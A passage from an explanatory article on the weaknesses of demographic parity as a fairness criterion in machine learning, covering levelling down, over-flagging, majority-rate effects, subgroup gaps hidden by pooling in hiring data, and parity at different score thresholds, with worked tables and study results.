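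Dwork and colleagues objected in *Fairness Through Awareness* that parity permits this. In what they call a self-fulfilling prophecy, an employer might even do it deliberately, to build a record of failure that seems to justify rejecting the group later. They also mention a milder version, in which firms know that auditors count interviews with minority candidates, so they invite enough of these candidates but take less care to invite the best. According to *Machine learning fairness notions*, people can game several fairness criteria in this way, but parity is particularly vulnerable.

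An employer can also select the wrong people by mistake. In another of Dwork and colleagues' examples, one group's culture steers its most talented students towards science and engineering and its less talented ones towards finance, while everyone else does the reverse. An organization that doesn't know this and looks for economics students will pick weak candidates from the first group and strong ones from the second. Ignoring group membership causes the error, because the same choice of subject indicates different levels of talent in the two groups.

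Equalized odds would rule out the random selection in the hiring example, and it doesn't conflict with parity there because the base rates are equal. But employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed, so they can't calculate true positive rates. They can compare predictive value among the people they hired, which is 80% and 20% in the example. Unequal base rates could also produce such a gap, though.

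As a remedy, Dwork and colleagues measure how different two people are for the task, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different, and let their chances of selection differ by at most this amount. This rule can conflict with parity when the groups' qualifications differ, so they enforce it strictly only within each group. That alone would still allow the random selection, which gives everyone in the protected group a 20% chance. So they also match each member of the protected group with similar members of the reference group, and give that person the average chance of their matches. In the example, qualified applicants would get an 80% chance and unqualified ones 5%, so about 16 of the 20 people selected would be qualified.

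Someone has to supply the similarity measure, which Dwork and colleagues describe as one of the most challenging parts of their approach. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) also adds a similar-treatment constraint to parity, because adjusting a model's outputs to reach parity can otherwise lead the model to treat similar people differently.

*Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) argues that maximizing a model's usefulness under parity fixes some of the weaknesses of parity alone. This works well against random selection, because the most accurate model at any pair of selection rates picks the highest-scoring people in each group. It doesn't help if the scores are poor, as in the economics example, but better information does. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) proves that,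 at the same selection rates, a better-informed predictor has at least as high a predictive value in every group.

### Levelling down

Raising the protected group's selection rate by one percentage point reduces the gap as much as lowering the reference group's rate by one point. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that developers who combine parity with maximum accuracy therefore level down by default. Selecting some borderline people in the protected group and rejecting some in the reference group usually achieves parity with the least loss of accuracy. Mittelstadt and colleagues count these rejections as levelling down if they weren't necessary to help the protected group, even though that group also gains.

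The table shows the possible downsides of avoiding such rejections. It extends the earlier example of two equal groups with 1% of people in each percentage point of estimated probability around the threshold.

| Rule | Protected group selected | Reference group selected | Ratio | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 30% | 50% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Parity, highest accuracy | 40% | 40% | 1 | 1.0 |
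| Parity, no added rejections | 50% | 50% | 1 | 2.0 |
| Ratio of 0.8, highest accuracy | 36% | 45% | 0.80 | 0.3 |
| At least 40% of each group | 40% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.5 |

Reaching parity without rejecting any more people loses twice as much accuracy, because the model has to select people further below the threshold. The four-fifths rule doesn't prevent levelling down either, since the most accurate way to meet it still lowers the reference group's selection rate by five percentage points.

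Mittelstadt and colleagues tested this with example code from two fairness toolkits. They ran Fairlearn's quick-start code on the Adult income data, using a decision tree deep enough to treat men and women differently. Enforcing parity raised women's selection rate and lowered men's. A reweighting method from IBM's AI Fairness 360 had the same effect on German credit data. They note that developers usually report only the gap between groups, which hides the men's loss. In Narla's more recent law-school result, the majority's predicted pass rate fell much further than the minority's rose.

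The results can be worse when a model fails to generalize. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite computer vision research by Dominik Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods narrowed gaps in true positive rates by lowering the average rate in every group.

They propose a minimum selection rate for every group, as in the table's last row. Rejecting more people from the reference group then doesn't help meet the constraint. When they raised the minimum on the Adult data, women's selection rate rose until it reached men's, and then both rose together. A lower minimum raised women's rate as much as ordinary parity training did, without reducing men's, and it preserved more accuracy. But they reported these results on the training data, and they used a separate cut-off for each group, which US employers can't do by race or sex. Zafar and colleagues avoid separate cut-offs with their requirement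 that members of the reference group who were already selected stay selected.

Setting a minimum rate also doesn't create vacancies, so an employer with 100 jobs can hire more people from one group only by hiring fewer from another. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that such losses are necessary. They also accept levelling down when it removes an unearned advantage, such as generous funding for men's college sports that a college can't afford to match for women. Levelling down can even help the disadvantaged group when it is a form of protest, as when Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licences while a dispute over same-sex marriage was unresolved. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that developers of fair models rarely offer any justification of this kind.

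### Flagging more people in every group

When a model predicts something harmful, such as default, a developer can bring the ratio close to one by flagging far more people in every group. This happened in two of the eight evaluations in Narla's September 2026 study, which used Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer to adjust each group's cut-off after training. The table shows the results for gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees. Lending Club's groups are income quartiles, and the agricultural groups are types of business.

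| Measure | Lending Club before | Lending Club after | Agricultural before | Agricultural after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to default | Under 4% | About 40% | About 2% | 16% to 19% |
| Actually defaulted | 20% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Ratio of predicted default rates | 2.78 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 1.04 |
| Difference | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.031 |

Suppose a lender refuses everyone the model flags. Out of 1,000 Lending Club borrowers, it would refuse fewer than 40 before the adjustment and about 400 after it. Only about 200 of the 1,000 default, so at least about 200 of the people it refused after the adjustment would have repaid.

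Counting approvals instead gives a very different ratio. The adjustment slightly worsened the ratio of the lowest approval rate among the income quartiles to the highest, from about 0.98 to about 0.97. The model would have passed a four-fifths test on approvals both before and after the adjustment.

The parity constraint probably isn't the main reason for the extra flags. Narla chose cut-offs that maximize balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of defaulters and repayers that the model classifies correctly. If b is the default rate and q is a borrower's probability of default, flagging that borrower improves balanced accuracy when

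q/b > (1 − q)/(1 − b), or equivalently q > b.

Without a fairness constraint, the best cut-off therefore falls from the usual 0.5 to 0.2 for Lending Club and 0.05 for the agricultural loans. Narla did not run an unconstrained model with the same objective, which would have separated the effect of this change from the effect of parity, so the results are weak evidence that parity constraints cause more flagging.

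A minimum approval rate would have prevented the increase. For example, requiring that at least 80% of each income quartile remain unflagged would still let the model flag as many people as actually default. Developers could also hold the overall rate constant, as a fixed number of vacancies does in hiring.

Across all eight evaluations, the adjustment reduced the difference in 9 of the 14 cases that started above 0.2 and increased it in 3 of the 4 that started below 0.05. Tiny groups explain four of the five failures among the cases above 0.2. For instance, the COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. When Narla counted only groups with at least 30 people, 13 of the 14 cases improved. Narla sensibly recommends checking the initial difference before applying the adjustment, but four cases with small initial differences are too few to establish a threshold.

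### Moving everyone to the majority's rate

Training for parity can also make a model select every group at the majority group's base rate. *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms* (Lei, Gohari and Farnia, 2024) proves that the most accurate model under exact parity does this when one group makes up more than half of the data and the labels are determined exactly by features and group membership.

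With two groups, shifting the smaller group's selection rate adds fewer errors than shifting the larger group's by the same amount, because it changes fewer decisions. This holds even if the larger group is only 51% of the population. If the selection rates may differ by at most T, the larger group's selection rate stays at its base rate, and the smaller group's ends up within T of it.

The pull is weaker when the labels are harder to predict. Each group's threshold then moves in inverse proportion to the group's size. If one group makes up 80% of the population and scores are spread evenly around the threshold, the change in the smaller group's selection rate closes 80% of the initial gap, and the change in the larger group's rate closes the other 20%.

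Lei and colleagues tested this by sampling data so that one group made up 80% of the sample. The table shows the share of each group to which their neural networks gave the favourable prediction. In COMPAS, that prediction is that the person will not reoffend, and in Adult, it is that the person has a high income. The penalty uses a smoothed version of the statistical parity difference.

| Training | COMPAS, non-white (80%) | COMPAS, white (20%) | Adult, men (80%) | Adult, women (20%) |
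|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | 46.0% | 74.7% | 26.0% | 7.7% |
| Parity penalty | 46.3% | 49.0% | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Parity penalty with reweighting | 61.6% | 62.5% | 16.6% | 15.4% |

The parity penalty had opposite effects on the two minorities. In COMPAS it levelled down, cutting the favourable rate for white defendants by 26 percentage points with no noticeable gain for anyone else. In Adult, women's favourable rate tripled while men's barely changed. Accuracy fell by less than two points in both cases, so overall accuracy and the statistical parity difference together would not have shown which group's predictions had changed.

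An experiment on celebrity photographs shows how misleading overall accuracy can be. The model predicted each person's gender, and the two groups were people with blond hair, who made up 80%, and everyone else. The model labelled 57.3% of the non-blond people as female before parity training and 98.8% afterwards, while accuracy across the whole data set stayed almost the same.

The last row of the table shows their remedy, a form of distributionally robust optimization, which trains the model for the worst case among several plausible versions of the data. Here the versions differ in the proportion of each group. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the model to reduce the sum of the loss and the parity penalty, and shifting weight between the groups to make that sum as large as possible. A second penalty keeps the weights close to the groups' real shares. Errors in the minority then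 count for more, and the common selection rate moves towards the midpoint between the groups' original rates.

The midpoint isn't necessarily better for either group. In COMPAS, both groups received favourable predictions more often than under the ordinary parity penalty. In Adult, both received them less often, and men ended up more than nine percentage points below their original rate. Reweighting lowered accuracy by a further 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points in these tests. It is useful for limiting the majority's influence, but a minimum rate better protects either group from losing favourable outcomes.

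The case for reweighting is stronger when organizations train a shared model. Lei and colleagues divided the Adult data among four simulated clients, one with mostly women and three with mostly men. With ordinary parity training, the shared model was 74.8% accurate for the first client, compared with 79.0% for a fair model trained on that client's own data. Reweighting raised the shared model's accuracy for that client to 79.3%.

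### Equal totals with unequal parts

Dwork and colleagues also object that parity for a group doesn't guarantee parity for parts of it. They imagine an advertiser that shows an advertisement to equal shares of two groups, but in the first group it chooses people likely to want the product, and in the second, people unlikely to want it. This satisfies parity, but a click strongly suggests that the person belongs to the first group.

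Job applications can hide a similar problem. In this example, each group sends 100 applications for warehouse jobs and 100 for finance jobs.

| Job | Protected group selected | Reference group selected | Difference | Smaller rate over larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Finance | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | −0.20 | 0.67 |
| Total | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 0 | 1 |

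Across both jobs combined, the two groups have exactly equal selection rates, although each job fails the four-fifths rule. Pooling the jobs can also create a gap that exists in neither job, if one group applies more often for the job that is harder to get.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found hidden gaps in real hiring recommendations. They studied about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games, screened the applications between 2018 and 2022. Its models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest ratio was 0.90 and the largest difference was 0.058, so the pooled results passed both the four-fifths rule and the common tolerance of 0.1.

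The researchers then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% had adverse impact against Black applicants, and these positions received about 26% of Black people's applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and about 15% of applications. At the most favoured group's rates, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have been recommended for the positions with adverse impact.

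Grouping positions by occupation still hid most of the problem. The ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, quotes Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, comparing the pattern to a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. The published figures look less symmetrical, since white applicants had the highest pooled rate and faced adverse impact in only 0.5% of positions. Pooling probably hid much of the unequal treatment by averaging positions that had large gaps with others that had small ones.

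pymetrics aims to remove bias from each of its models. In a study it funded, outside researchers found that the seven models they inspected had constraints against adverse impact. Even with such constraints, a model can fail in use if applicants differ from the people in its training data.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position, which fits the US guidelines' focus on individual jobs. By contrast, New York City's guidance for bias audits includes an example that pools a vendor's data from several employers. Testing each position separately leaves less data for each test. About 60% of applicants in the study didn't report their race, and the researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported it. A training penalty such as SAFER can cover many subgroups at once, but it applies almost no correction to very small ones.

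### Parity at one threshold

The pymetrics study used a cut-off of 0.5, as the company advised, but some employers split recommended applicants into "recommend" and "highly recommend". A model can have equal selection rates at the 0.5 cut-off and very unequal rates at the cut-off for "highly recommend".

For example, suppose half of the protected group scores 0.6 and half scores 0.4, while half of the reference group scores 0.9 and half scores 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, the model selects 50% of each group, and the average score is also 0.5 in both. But at a threshold of 0.8, the model selects half of the reference group and nobody from the protected group.

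*Constrained Reweighting of Distributions* (2023) distinguishes two definitions of parity for scores. The stricter one requires equal selection rates at every threshold, so the groups' scores must have the same distribution. The weaker one requires only equal average scores, which the example has. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) trains for the weaker one.

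In *Retiring ΔDP* (2023), Xiaotian Han and colleagues proposed two measures of the stricter kind. One is the area between the two groups' density curves, which show how common each score is. The other is the area between their cumulative curves, which show the share of each group at or below each score. If F0 and F1 are the cumulative curves, the second area is

∫ |F0(t) − F1(t)| dt, for t from 0 to 1.

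At any threshold, the gap between the curves equals the gap in selection rates. The area between the curves is therefore the average absolute statistical parity difference over all thresholds. In the example, the difference is 0.5 for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.9, and zero elsewhere, so the average is 0.3.

Developers can also train a model to reduce differences between the groups' whole score distributions. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) proves that two squared distances between score distributions allow efficient training on small batches. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) penalizes a distance that is zero only when the groups' distributions are identical. In tests on four tabular data sets and one image data set, the penalty reduced parity gaps while keeping accuracy competitive.

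Matching the whole distribution across groups can reduce accuracy without helping anyone if decisions depend on only a small part of it. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri, 2026) therefore enforces parity only in chosen regions, such as the highest scores.

For an employer that hires very few applicants, the highest scores matter most, and an average over thresholds can miss a serious disparity among those scores. If the model selects 1% of the protected group and 2% of the reference group at every threshold between 0.9 and 1, that range adds only 0.001 to Han and colleagues' second measure, although the disparate impact ratio is 0.5 throughout.
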